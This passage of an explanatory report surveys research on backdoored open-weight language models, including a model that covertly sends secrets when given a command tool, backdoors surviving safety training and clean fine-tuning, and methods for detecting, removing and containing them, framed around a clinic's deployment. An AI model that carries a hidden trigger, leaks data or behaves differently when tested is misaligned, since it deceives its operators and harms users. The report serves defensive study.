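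In *Model-as-a-Trojan* (October 2026), Haryati and Zychlinski of JFrog describe fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about eight billion weights, so that its own situation triggers an attack. At the start of a conversation, the model checks whether it has a tool for running commands. If it does, it sends a secret from the computer to the attacker and then answers the user normally. The behaviour continued in all 20 combinations of prompt and tool format they tried, even under system prompts that forbade it.

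Without such a tool, the model behaves like any other chat model, so an operator who tested it in an ordinary chat window before connecting the tools would not see the backdoor act. The clinic's assistant would probably not activate this backdoor, because it can use a calendar but can't run commands. But an attacker might train another model with a backdoor that responds to the calendar.

The researchers ran the attack in a closed laboratory with invented secrets and proved each theft by reconstructing the secret from network records. They also found that restricting and recording the computer's outgoing connections could stop the attack or expose it. The attack worked only if the system around the model ran the command without asking anyone for approval, gave the command access to a secret, and left some route to the outside open.

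Several of these demonstrations come from companies that sell security products and benefit from alarming results. However, independent academic experiments, including those of Souly and colleagues, support the central claim that a small amount of fine-tuning can add a backdoor without obviously degrading ordinary answers. The demonstrations provide less evidence about whether such a backdoor would harm the public. An attacker would also have to persuade operators to choose the model, and the trigger would have to appear in a system where the model could do damage.

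### The missing real case

As of early December 2026, no one had publicly confirmed a deliberately planted backdoor in the weights of a chat model that the public was using. The malicious models that security firms have confirmed on public hubs used code in the files, altered templates or both.

An intruder who breaks into the hub itself could also replace a trusted developer's files. A July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset. The company reported finding no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

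Poisoned weights may be rare because criminals have easier methods. A thief can steal passwords within days by hiding ready-made malware in a repository. To steal them through a backdoor in the weights, he would have to train the model and wait for someone to deploy it with the right tools. An attacker who wanted to influence many organisations for years would have more reason to make the effort, and would also try harder to remain hidden.

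The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety, because a case would be hard to confirm. When Düzgün found the Mir2k models, he could point to the hidden program and the template that helped start it. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* argues that an investigator can identify a suspicious piece of ordinary code and work out what it could do, but a model has no such piece to examine.

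To confirm a backdoor in the weights, an investigator would first have to find the trigger and show that it reliably changes the model's behaviour, and then find evidence that someone intended the change, such as the poisoned training data or the attacker's messages. CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1 got only as far as the first step.

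## Whether further training removes a backdoor

The clinic can't tell whether its model's weights contain a backdoor, but it might hope to remove one by fine-tuning the model on its own clean data. Experiments show that this usually weakens a backdoor, sometimes almost to nothing, but does not reliably remove it. A supplier therefore can't safely assure the clinic that fine-tuning will overwrite anything bad and that the model's origin hardly matters. Researchers have taken the idea seriously. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, proposed fine-tuning a suspect model on a small clean dataset. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, cite a 2022 paper titled *Fine-tuning is all you need to mitigate backdoor attacks*.

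### Why clean data can miss a backdoor

Fine-tuning changes a model in small steps. For each batch of examples, the training program calculates how much the model's error (its "loss") would change if a given weight rose slightly. These numbers, one for each weight, make up the gradient. The program then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, written η, sets the size of the step.

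Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, used this to estimate what one step on clean data does to a backdoor. Their backdoor loss is low when the model is likely to give the attacker's response to the trigger, so a low loss means a strong backdoor. After one clean step,

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η × (backdoor gradient · clean gradient).

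The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. If the total is positive, the clean step strengthens the backdoor. If it is negative, the step weakens the backdoor, and if it is close to zero, the backdoor barely changes.

As an example, suppose a model has three weights, the learning rate is 0.01, and the backdoor loss is 0.10, which means a 90% chance of the attacker's response. The gradient of the backdoor loss is (3, 0, 4), so small changes to the second weight do not affect the backdoor.

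| Clean gradient | Dot product | New backdoor loss | Chance of the attacker's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 5, 0) | 0 | 0.10 | 90% |
| (−2, 5, −1) | −10 | 0.20 | 82% |
| (1, 5, 0.5) | 5 | 0.05 | 95% |

In the top row, the clean data change only the second weight, so the model improves at its ordinary work and the backdoor stays unchanged. The clinic's data could have nearly this effect if no example contains the trigger or contradicts the attacker's response. Hao and colleagues' results fit this account, since ordinary safety data weakened a backdoor with one trigger topic much more than one that needed a pair of topics.

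Different skills share many weights in a real model, so the dot product of their gradients is seldom exactly zero. Zhan and colleagues measured it in three backdoored models and found it was negative each time, which correctly predicted that clean training would weaken the backdoors. But the gradients change after every training step, so the formula cannot predict how much of a backdoor will remain after thousands of steps.

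### Sleeper Agents

The best-known evidence against the supplier's assurance is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published in January 2024. They built models with backdoors, including some that wrote insecure code when triggered, and then gave them safety training. According to Huang and colleagues, some of the backdoors survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that scores well on tasks. In adversarial training, people look for inputs that make the model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. Adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely instead of removing the backdoor behaviour.

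Li, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* that the backdoors persisted most in the largest models. In one case, a model wrote slightly more insecure code after reinforcement learning than before. Zhan and colleagues report that Hubinger's team considered chance and the model's improved ability as possible explanations.

### Coding agents after clean training

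Zhan and colleagues' own experiments, from October 2026, are closer to how companies now build products on other people's models. The researchers put a backdoor into three open-weight coding models. When a model read text containing the trigger, it issued a command to send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The researchers then acted as an unsuspecting developer, fine-tuning each model on 5,000 clean records of agents fixing software faults, in almost five passes, followed by reinforcement learning on similar tasks.

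| Model size (weights) | Attack success rate before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning removed almost none of what remained. However, reinforcement learning ran for only 150 updates, compared with 3,000 for fine-tuning, and its learning rate was one-hundredth as large. More updates or a higher learning rate might have removed more. Each figure comes from 100 triggered tests, so changes of one percentage point are too small to be meaningful. In a second set of tests, which placed the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task, the largest model's rate of backdoor behavior rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but it is unclear whether a repeat of the experiment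 would show the same increase.

A backdoor that works one time in five is still dangerous in an agent that meets the trigger repeatedly. If the agent met it in ten unrelated tasks, the chance of at least one theft would be

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

How much of the backdoor survives also depends heavily on details of the training. In an earlier version of the experiment, where some of the datasets overlapped, fine-tuning left 40% on the 7-billion-weight model and 49% on the smallest one, instead of 20% and 8%.

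These figures are for a backdoor that the supplier had not prepared to survive further training. When the supplier did prepare the 7-billion-weight model for this, the attack success rate after both stages was 76%. The prepared and unprepared versions each solved 27 of 300 test problems afterwards, so a developer who checked only ordinary performance could not have told them apart.

The largest model is a less convincing example of a hidden backdoor, because a developer who compared it with the original would have noticed that something was wrong. It solved 101 of the 300 problems before the researchers added the backdoor but only 20 afterwards, and clean training did not restore its ability.

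More clean training did little when it repeated the same data, but the rate fell sharply with new data. Another 3,100 updates on the same records lowered the rate on the 7-billion-weight model from 20% to 17%. The researchers then switched to 4,871 new records, and after a further 3,100 updates the rate was 2%. Based on the formula, this may be because once a model has learned its clean examples well, their gradient is small and further steps change little. But the new records were also a different kind of data, showing failed attempts at the tasks, and the researchers did not check whether training on failures had made the model worse at its job.

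### The same treatment, different results

Other experiments show that clean training weakens backdoors. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports this effect for backdoors that made a model repeat a long planted text exactly. In *MetaBackdoor*, clean training weakened the length-triggered backdoor but did not remove it.

The effect of further training varies so much that an operator could not predict it for its own model. Li and colleagues backdoored five chat models to comply with harmful requests when triggered, then fine-tuned them on safety data. The average attack success rate fell from 68% to 1% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 65% to 3% on Qwen3-8B, but only from 81% to 53% on Llama-3.1-8B.

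How much further training weakens a backdoor also depends on the type of trigger. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on examples of refusing harmful requests. This cut the attack success rate from 78% to 24% when the trigger was a sentence structure and from 84% to 58% when it was an inserted string of characters. When the trigger was a writing style, the rate fell only from 93% to 88%.

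Both experiments gave the defender an advantage, because the training examples directly contradicted the behaviour the attacker wanted. The clinic's examples would be questions about medicines and appointments, which would not contradict a backdoor that leaks patients' data. The volunteer who compressed the clinic's model probably didn't remove a backdoor by accident either. When Iwahana and colleagues compressed their backdoored models to 4 bits per weight, the attacks still worked 69% to 88% of the time.

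### Removing a backdoor on purpose

Several methods published in 2026 go further than ordinary fine-tuning. Iwahana and colleagues, mostly at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, add a second backdoor, which they call a dummy, with a trigger they know. They then train the model to respond properly when that trigger appears. This usually removes the attacker's backdoor as well, apparently because the two share internal mechanisms. The researchers found that triggers with the same purpose shifted the model's internal signals in similar directions, even when one was a word and the other a writing style.

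The defender must know what the attacker wanted the model to do, but doesn't need to know the trigger. When Iwahana and colleagues tried to remove a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests by using a dummy that made it insult the user, the method largely failed. The clinic would have to guess whether an attacker wanted the model to give wrong doses, leak records or recommend a pharmacy. It could add a dummy for each possibility, but this would take more computing and might make the model's ordinary answers worse.

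Huang and colleagues, at ServiceNow Research and several Canadian universities, tried a similar method on agents built from Qwen3-8B. In 115 experiments, adding the defender's backdoor alone erased the original backdoor about 56% of the time. In other cases the original survived, weakened, or began to set off the defender's chosen action instead of the attacker's. Training away the defender's backdoor then removed most of the remaining originals.

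Huang and colleagues' method worked even though the defender's backdoor and the attacker's usually had different purposes, such as deleting a file and transferring money. This seems to contradict the NTT result. A possible explanation is that all of their backdoors had the same form, in which the agent announced that it had recognised a trigger and then carried out an extra task. These backdoors may therefore have been more alike internally than one that produces an insult and one that produces a harmful answer. A real attacker would have no reason to make a backdoor announce itself, so the method may work less well outside the laboratory.

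Li and colleagues' method uses pruning, which means switching off parts of a model or greatly reducing their influence. It first searches for text strings that make the model comply with harmful requests, as the attacker's trigger would. It then finds the neurons (small units within the model) that respond unusually to those strings and reduces their influence. On average, this affected only about 0.1% of the neurons.

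| Method | Tested on | Attack success rate before | Attack success rate after | Effect on ordinary ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy backdoor, attacker's purpose known (Iwahana and colleagues) | Three chat models of 7 to 8 billion weights | 55% to 93% | 0% to 7% | Quality score between 4% higher and 13% lower |
| Dummy backdoor, wrong purpose (Iwahana and colleagues) | The same three models | 80% to 83% | 48% to 84% | Quality score between 2% higher and 19% lower |
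| Defender's backdoor in agents (Huang and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | About 100% | Under 5% in 35 of 40 runs | About 4 percentage points fewer tasks completed in one variant |
| Neuron pruning (Li and colleagues) | Five chat models of 7 to 9 billion weights | 30% to 82%, average 65% | 0% to 10%, average 2.5% | About 3% lower on average |

Iwahana and colleagues describe their method's effect on ordinary answers as insubstantial, which is fair for the Llama and Qwen models, but the Mistral model lost 10% to 13% of its quality score when they cleaned it after training. A clinic might accept that loss to remove a confirmed backdoor, but it would be a large loss for a model that may be clean. Some older methods reduce quality far more. BEEAR, for example, cut a backdoor's success rate from 84% to 8% but lowered the model's quality score from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10, which would make the model useless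 to patients.

Most of these tests used models with fewer than 10 billion weights. Pruning also worked on a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, where it reduced the average attack success rate from 57% to 7%. The dummy method reduced the rate to at most 3% on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion weights, but the researchers had added the dummy during the same training that planted the attacker's backdoor. A clinic that downloads a finished model can only add the dummy afterwards.

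The dummy method took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor for each of the smaller models, so computing costs need not deter operators. A greater worry is that an attacker could prepare for it. Iwahana and colleagues did not test their method against an attacker who knew about it, and the coding-agent study shows that preparation can greatly help a backdoor survive ordinary fine-tuning.

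### Measuring removal without the trigger

The researchers in all these studies planted the backdoors themselves, so they could test the trigger before and after further training. The clinic does not know the trigger, so it cannot do this. Its tests would probably find nothing wrong before or after the training, whether the training had removed a backdoor, had failed to remove one, or had never been needed.

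Partial removal can make a backdoor harder to find. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains the trigger and the clinic checks 5,000 conversations. If the backdoor always works, the clinic has about a 39% chance of seeing at least one bad answer. If clean training has reduced the backdoor's success rate to 20%, that chance falls to about 10%. Fewer patients would get bad answers, but the clinic would be more likely to conclude that the model was clean.

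The search in Li and colleagues' pruning method accepted a string only if it worked at least 90% as well as the attacker's real trigger. An operator like the clinic doesn't know the real trigger, so it would have to choose a cut-off some other way. The search looks for strings that make a model comply with harmful requests, so it may miss a backdoor with a different purpose, such as changing a dose.

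A defender who adds a dummy backdoor can check that it has been removed, but its removal is not good evidence that the attacker's backdoor is gone too. In experiments where the dummy had a different purpose from the attacker's backdoor, the dummy's success rate fell to 2% or less, while the attacker's backdoor still worked 48% to 84% of the time.

Even a test with the correct trigger measures only the model's behaviour, so it can miss traces of the backdoor that remain inside the model. Huang and colleagues found traces of the trigger in the internal signals of a treated model that answered triggered requests normally. Some of their other models still detected a trigger and reported it in their output, but refused to carry out the harmful action. Nobody has shown that such traces do harm, but they are a reason to test the model again after any further training.

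If the clinic distrusts the fine-tuner or the volunteer, a simpler option is to download the weights from the original developer, check the file's digital fingerprint, and pay for its own medical fine-tuning. This avoids anything the other two suppliers added, and the clinic doesn't have to prove that it removed a backdoor. It would still have to trust the developer and the developer's data.

Fine-tuning can also activate hidden behaviour. *Watch your steps* (2025) demonstrated that an attacker can build a model that passes safety tests and misbehaves only after a user fine-tunes it. *All-in-One* (2026), by Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, showed that pruning or merging a model could activate hidden behaviour too, as compression can. The clinic should therefore repeat its tests on the final version, after all such changes.

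## Testing a model before deployment

A model can pass thousands of tests and still contain a backdoor, because most tests never include the trigger. Suppose a large public service is about to adopt a chat model with a backdoor. One conversation in 100,000 contains the trigger, and the backdoor then works 94% of the time. The chance that 10,000 realistic test conversations produce at least one bad answer is

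1 − (1 − 0.94/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9%.

If the service handles a million conversations a day, its users will get about nine bad answers daily. Testers would need about 320,000 conversations for a 95% chance of getting at least one bad answer, and they would also have to recognise it.

If a model gives no bad answers in 10,000 tests, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 conversations in 10,000 go wrong. At a million conversations a day, that still allows up to about 300 bad answers daily.

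The calculation also makes testing look more effective than it is, because it assumes that test conversations contain the trigger as often as real ones. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a trigger can be ordinary context, such as the current year in a system prompt, and that models with such backdoors pass standard safety evaluations.

Researchers have therefore developed methods that look for the backdoor itself. *SilentCall* (2026) describes some that need the training data and others that need the model's weights or a set of clean examples.

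### Screening the training data

A developer can look for poisoned examples before training a model on them. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tried this after they had fine-tuned open-weight Qwen models to favour one politician covertly under narrow conditions. They drew 100 transcripts at random from each of five datasets and had a second language model, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how worrying each transcript was. They measured precision, the share of the highest-rated transcripts that were poisoned.

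The monitor identified poisoned transcripts even when they made up a small share of the data, but its precision fell as they became rarer. The smallest share tested was 3.125%, so a sample of 100 would contain only about three poisoned transcripts, too few for a reliable estimate. Precision also doesn't measure how many poisoned transcripts the monitor missed.

A monitor inevitably loses some precision when poisoned examples are rare. Suppose it flags 95% of poisoned examples and 1% of clean ones. A fine-tuning dataset of 100,000 examples contains 90 poisoned ones, about as many as Souly and colleagues needed to backdoor GPT-3.5-turbo. The monitor would flag about 86 poisoned examples and 999 clean ones, so only 8% of its warnings would be right. But a person could read all 1,085 flagged examples in a few days, and the four or five poisoned examples that remained would probably be too few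 to create the backdoor.

The same monitor would be much less practical for pretraining data. If a web page averages 1,000 tokens, the largest dataset in the 250-document experiment held about 260 million pages, and the monitor would flag 2.6 million clean ones.

Screening also relies on each poisoned example looking suspicious by itself, which did not happen in the experiment where a model passed on bad behaviour through sequences of numbers. It also cannot detect a change made outside the data, such as an edit to the finished weights or the altered training program that Lu and colleagues used.

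### Questioning the finished model

A tester who can only talk to the model can still ask it about hidden aims. Lamerton and Roger asked directly, wrote the start of an answer for the model to continue, and let it write both sides of a conversation. They also used an automated auditor, Petri, to hold longer conversations in invented situations. These audits did poorly when the auditors did not know whom the hidden bias served.

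Making a model's answers more random can expose some backdoors. Standard alignment benchmarks missed the date-triggered backdoor described earlier, which leaked passwords. But Haryati and Zychlinski report that the experimenters could catch it by questioning the model at a high temperature, a setting that makes it choose unlikely words more often.

If a model is connected to tools, testers also need to record what it does. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden behaviour in AI, notes that an attacker who targets an agent may want it to take a harmful action rather than write harmful text. The password-leaking model never mentioned the leak in its visible replies. The clinic should therefore connect its assistant to a dummy appointment calendar during testing and record every request the assistant sends to the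 calendar.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Anyone who has the model's files can try to work out the trigger. Guessing tokens at random is impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token triggers. More systematic searches have also done poorly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that in one public competition, gradient-based searches recovered only about 16% of triggers, about the same as random sampling of sentences.

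*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, greatly narrows the search for a backdoor's trigger by getting the model to repeat its own poisoned training examples. Language models memorise part of their training data, and the study found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more exactly than clean examples. The resulting scanner needs only the model's files.

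1. The scanner gives the model the markers that normally come before a user's message, but no message. The model then makes up a conversation, which often resembles one from its training data. The scanner collects 510 outputs under different settings.
2. It finds strings of characters that recur in these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts the recurring text into possible triggers, puts each in front of a few questions, and scores the model's reaction. It keeps the ten most suspicious.
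4. It puts each of the ten in front of 24 simple questions on different subjects. If one of them makes the answers much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor.

Apart from small corrections, the score in the third step is

score = 0.2A + 0.6H + 0.2D,

averaged over the questions. A low score is suspicious. A measures how much the model connects the question to the possible trigger. It tends to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

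H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the model's next token is. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a 97% chance and the other three have 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits. A trigger that makes the attacker's response nearly certain therefore lowers the entropy. D is the scaled logarithm of the probability of the model's ordinary answer. D also falls when the trigger replaces that answer with another.

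The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Li and colleagues also found that words other than the original trigger could activate a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that gave one fixed, hostile response when triggered. It found 36 (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, the search returned part of the hostile response instead of the trigger. In the other two, the second step lost the trigger. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered.

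The 41 models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion weights, but they all had the same trigger and the same response. The results are therefore good evidence that the scanner works on different models, but weak evidence that it works on different backdoors. In the 39 models that the researchers poisoned, half of the training examples contained the trigger. If an attacker used only a few dozen poisoned examples among thousands, the model might have fewer poisoned examples to repeat.

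They also ran two older methods on some of the same models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the new scanner detected 83% of the backdoors. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the attacker's response, detected 77%, and ICLScan, which must be given that response in advance, detected 42%. The comparison used only 12 models, so the lead over BAIT amounts to less than one model.

Users of the scanner don't need to know the attacker's response in advance, but its last step requires a measure that can detect that response. The study used two measures, the similarity of the answers and a security check on code. A backdoor that doubled doses would produce different text for each medicine, so neither measure would be likely to detect it. The clinic would need someone to design a medical measure. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the response is fixed and may miss other kinds of backdoor.

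The first step can also fail. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried it on a backdoored model they had trained to respond to the meaning of a message rather than to a fixed phrase, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. Tanveer ran a smaller version of the test, with 39 outputs per model. A model trained on poisoned data repeated the attacker's response 31 times but never the trigger, and a model with directly edited weights repeated neither. These results come from single models, but the edited model's result is unsurprising because it had no poisoned examples to memorise.

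Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker who expects such a scan could make a backdoor harder to find.

### How much an alarm would mean

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the scanner's false-alarm rate is f, the chance of no false alarms among 13 clean models is (1 − f)¹³. This chance is 5% when f is about 20%, so the experiment can't rule out a rate that high at the usual 95% confidence level.

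Suppose a hub scans 10,000 models and ten of them are poisoned (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real share). At the study's detection rate of 88%, the scanner would find about nine of the ten. The number of clean models it flagged would depend on its false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Clean models flagged | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | About 2,000 | 0.4% |
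| 1% | About 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | About 10 | 47% |

The true false-alarm rate could be much lower than 20%. To show that it is below 0.1%, researchers would have to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

An alarm from this scanner is easier to check than a bare verdict because it comes with a possible trigger. The clinic could add that text to ordinary questions and see what the model does. In the study, the clean model that came closest to a false alarm gave very similar answers after a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology. A person could read those answers and judge whether they were harmful. Checking 2,000 models this way would be a lot of work for a hub, but a clinic could manage to check a single alarm.

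If the scanner misses 12% of poisoned models, about one in 8,000 of the models that pass would be poisoned, compared with one in 1,000 before the scan. But this applies only to backdoors like those in the study. If a scan can't detect a certain kind of backdoor, passing it barely changes the probability that a model has one.

### Reading internal signals

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Testers who can read them may see signs of a backdoor that don't appear in the model's answers. Lamerton and Roger describe an earlier exercise in which methods that examined models' internals could recover hidden objectives, while direct questioning succeeded 0% of the time.

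A linear probe, the simplest of these methods, computes a score from a weighted sum of the model's activations. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), probes detected when experimental models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. This means that a randomly chosen triggered prompt had a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Some of these probes were built from generic pairs of contrasting prompts, which did not require knowing the trigger.

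However, a probe reacts only when the trigger is in the model's input, so testers would still have to include it in their prompts before deployment. A probe is therefore more useful for monitoring a deployed model. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also cautions that the same signal may not appear in other model families or in backdoors designed to avoid it.

Sparse autoencoders give a more detailed view by separating the activations into many features. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used them on models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but those that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, so turning off such a feature might not stop the behaviour. Unlike the researchers, the clinic would also not know the triggers.

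Testers can use Haselhorst and colleagues' method, published in September 2026, without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour. They take a public model they believe is clean and fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations closely match those of the suspect model. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect model's ordinary processing but not its hidden behaviour.

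The tester then gives both models a larger set of prompts and looks for differences. For each prompt,

difference = the sum over all layers of (1 − cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the two models' activations, treated as arrows in a space with many dimensions. If the arrows point the same way in every layer, the difference is zero. Haselhorst and colleagues compared 518 groups of ten prompts each and ranked the groups by their average difference.

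In tests on eight backdoored models, prompts with the real trigger were between 7 and 205 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. A tester would not have those prompts, but related ones stood out too. One backdoor activated only when a user was obsessed with a particular series of novels. General prompts about the novels were 6.1 standard deviations above average, and prompts about obsession with other fiction were 2.7 above. A tester who saw both groups near the top of the list could guess what to try next.

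The test was easier than a real search, because the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. The method also ranks the groups for every model, including a clean one, so a tester who read the top 5% would always have 26 groups to consider and would have to decide whether any of them indicated a trigger. The method would help less with a trigger made of random characters, which has no related subjects. All the models had 7 to 9 billion weights, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

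If the 10,000 ordinary prompts included little medicine, the clinic's model might stand out on medical subjects because of its legitimate medical training. Adding many medical prompts would reduce that problem. But if the trigger was a common pair of medical topics, the added prompts might contain it, and the clean model could then learn the hidden behaviour too.

In a preliminary test on one backdoor, attempts to hide it from this method also made it unreliable.

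### Comparing the weights

A tester can also look for a backdoor without running the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible*, published in November 2026, describes a method that subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, then calculates how strongly the changed weights react to each token in the vocabulary.

Large reactions are common in harmless models, because any fine-tuning of the same original tends to strengthen the response to the same tokens. In two unrelated clean models, the results had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's reaction with its reactions in several clean fine-tuned models:

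z = (reaction in the suspect − average reaction in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models.

Suppose one token (a word or part of a word) has a reaction of 30 in the suspect model, and its reactions in the clean models average 29 with a standard deviation of 2. Its z is 0.5. Another token has a reaction of 12 in the suspect model, and its reactions in the clean models average 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its z is 4. The second token is more suspicious, even though its reaction is smaller. The method reports the token with the highest z.

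In all 14 ordinary backdoored models, the reported token was part of the trigger. The models used only six different triggers, so they were not 14 independent tests. None had more than half a billion weights, and all had learned the same artificial task. A tester also needs the exact original model and about five clean versions fine-tuned from it, although these can be trained for a different task.

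The method can also classify a model as backdoored or clean. At first it wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they had been fine-tuned with a different learning rate. After a correction it flagged none of the six, but six models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 39%. An attacker who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

Model size may be a greater obstacle for the clinic. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible* cites another weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on one with 7 billion (0.5 is chance). It also quotes the TrojAI programme's conclusion that weight analysis works best on small models and gets significantly worse on large, complex ones.

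Tanveer's study, also from November 2026, combined weight comparison with other checks. Its scanner tries rare tokens, looks for unusual activations and searches the output for harmful tool requests, without carrying them out. It can also work without a clean original, as it did in most of the main test, which covered 22 models.

| True state | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
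| Backdoored (5 models) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17 models) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

Every "backdoored" verdict in this test was correct. But the suspicious models included a backdoored one, and an operator who rejected them all would have had nothing left to use. Tanveer also refined the scanner's rules using models from this group, so the scanner may do worse on new models.

In a separate comparison, the weight check flagged both an honestly fine-tuned model and a poisoned one. Their largest anomaly scores were almost the same, at 14.1 and 14.6.

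No test of the weights is guaranteed to find every backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible* cites proofs that someone who constructs the weights of certain kinds of neural network can hide a backdoor from any practical inspection of those weights. These proofs do not cover every chat model or every way of making a backdoor, and some theorists argue that backdoors learned from poisoned data can be recovered.

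### What the clinic could test

After checking the file and its chat template, the clinic could run several of these tests on its downloaded model, though it would probably need to hire a specialist.

| Test | What it requires | Could the clinic arrange it? |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning | A working copy of the model | Yes |
| Trigger reconstruction | The model's files and a suitable computer | Yes |
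| Activation matching | The files, a clean related model and ordinary prompts | Yes, for about the cost of a short fine-tuning run |
| Weight comparison | The files, the exact original and several clean fine-tuned versions | Only if it can identify the original |
| Data screening | The training data | Only with the suppliers' help |

Testing should start with questioning the assistant, because this is cheap and tests it as patients will use it. The testers should hold long conversations, change the date, combine common medical topics, and use the clinic's real system prompt and leaflets. At least one tester should be a pharmacist or doctor, who can recognise a wrong dose. These tests may also find ordinary errors, so the clinic could benefit even if there is no backdoor.

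Trigger reconstruction is the next most useful test, because it has the best published results on models of about this size and produces a trigger the clinic can try. The clinic could then use activation matching to look for triggers based on a topic. Weight comparison is not yet a sensible basis for accepting or rejecting a model with several billion weights.

Scanning the compressed copy that the clinic will run may be difficult, because the published scans mostly used models in their original format. The one backdoored model that Tanveer's scanner missed was linked to the compressed GGUF format, but the study did not establish that the format caused the miss. The clinic could scan the fine-tuner's full-precision model, compress it itself, and repeat the questioning on the compressed version.

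Only the suppliers can provide the training data. The fine-tuner could give the clinic its medical examples or, if they contain private information, let an independent specialist screen them. The developer would have to do its own screening of the pretraining data. The clinic should also ask both suppliers for records of how they trained the model.

If the clinic instead rented a closed model over the internet, it could prompt the model but could not scan its weights or activations. It would have to ask the developer to run those scans and to report how many clean and backdoored models the developer had used to check that the scans work.

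## Limiting the damage of a compromised model in service

No test reliably finds a backdoor, so the clinic should assume the model might be compromised when it sets up its assistant. Much of what the clinic can do is ordinary computer security, such as checking where files came from and giving each program only the access it needs. Government agencies have published such advice since at least April 2024, when *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), announced recommendations for organisations that run AI systems built by others.

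These measures can stop a compromised model from sending a patient's records to a stranger, but they are much less effective at stopping it from telling the patient to take the wrong dose.

### What a hash and a signature prove

The digital fingerprints mentioned earlier are cryptographic hashes, which a program calculates from the entire contents of a file. With SHA-256, a standard method, the result is one of 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible numbers, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. If the clinic records the hash of the file it tested and recalculates it each time before starting the model, it will notice any change.

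A hash does not show who made the file. Suppose the fine-tuner posts a hash beside its model. An intruder who takes over the page can replace the model and the hash together, and the two will still match. A digital signature guards against this with a pair of linked keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and gives everyone the public key:

signature = Sign(private key, hashes of the files)

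Check(public key, hashes of the files, signature) = valid or invalid

Unless the intruder also steals the private key, he can't produce a signature that passes the check.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) format for signing models. A model usually comes as several files, so the publisher lists the hash of each one and signs the list. One signature can cover the weights, settings and datasets. If someone altered the chat template, verification would fail as long as the file containing it was on the list.

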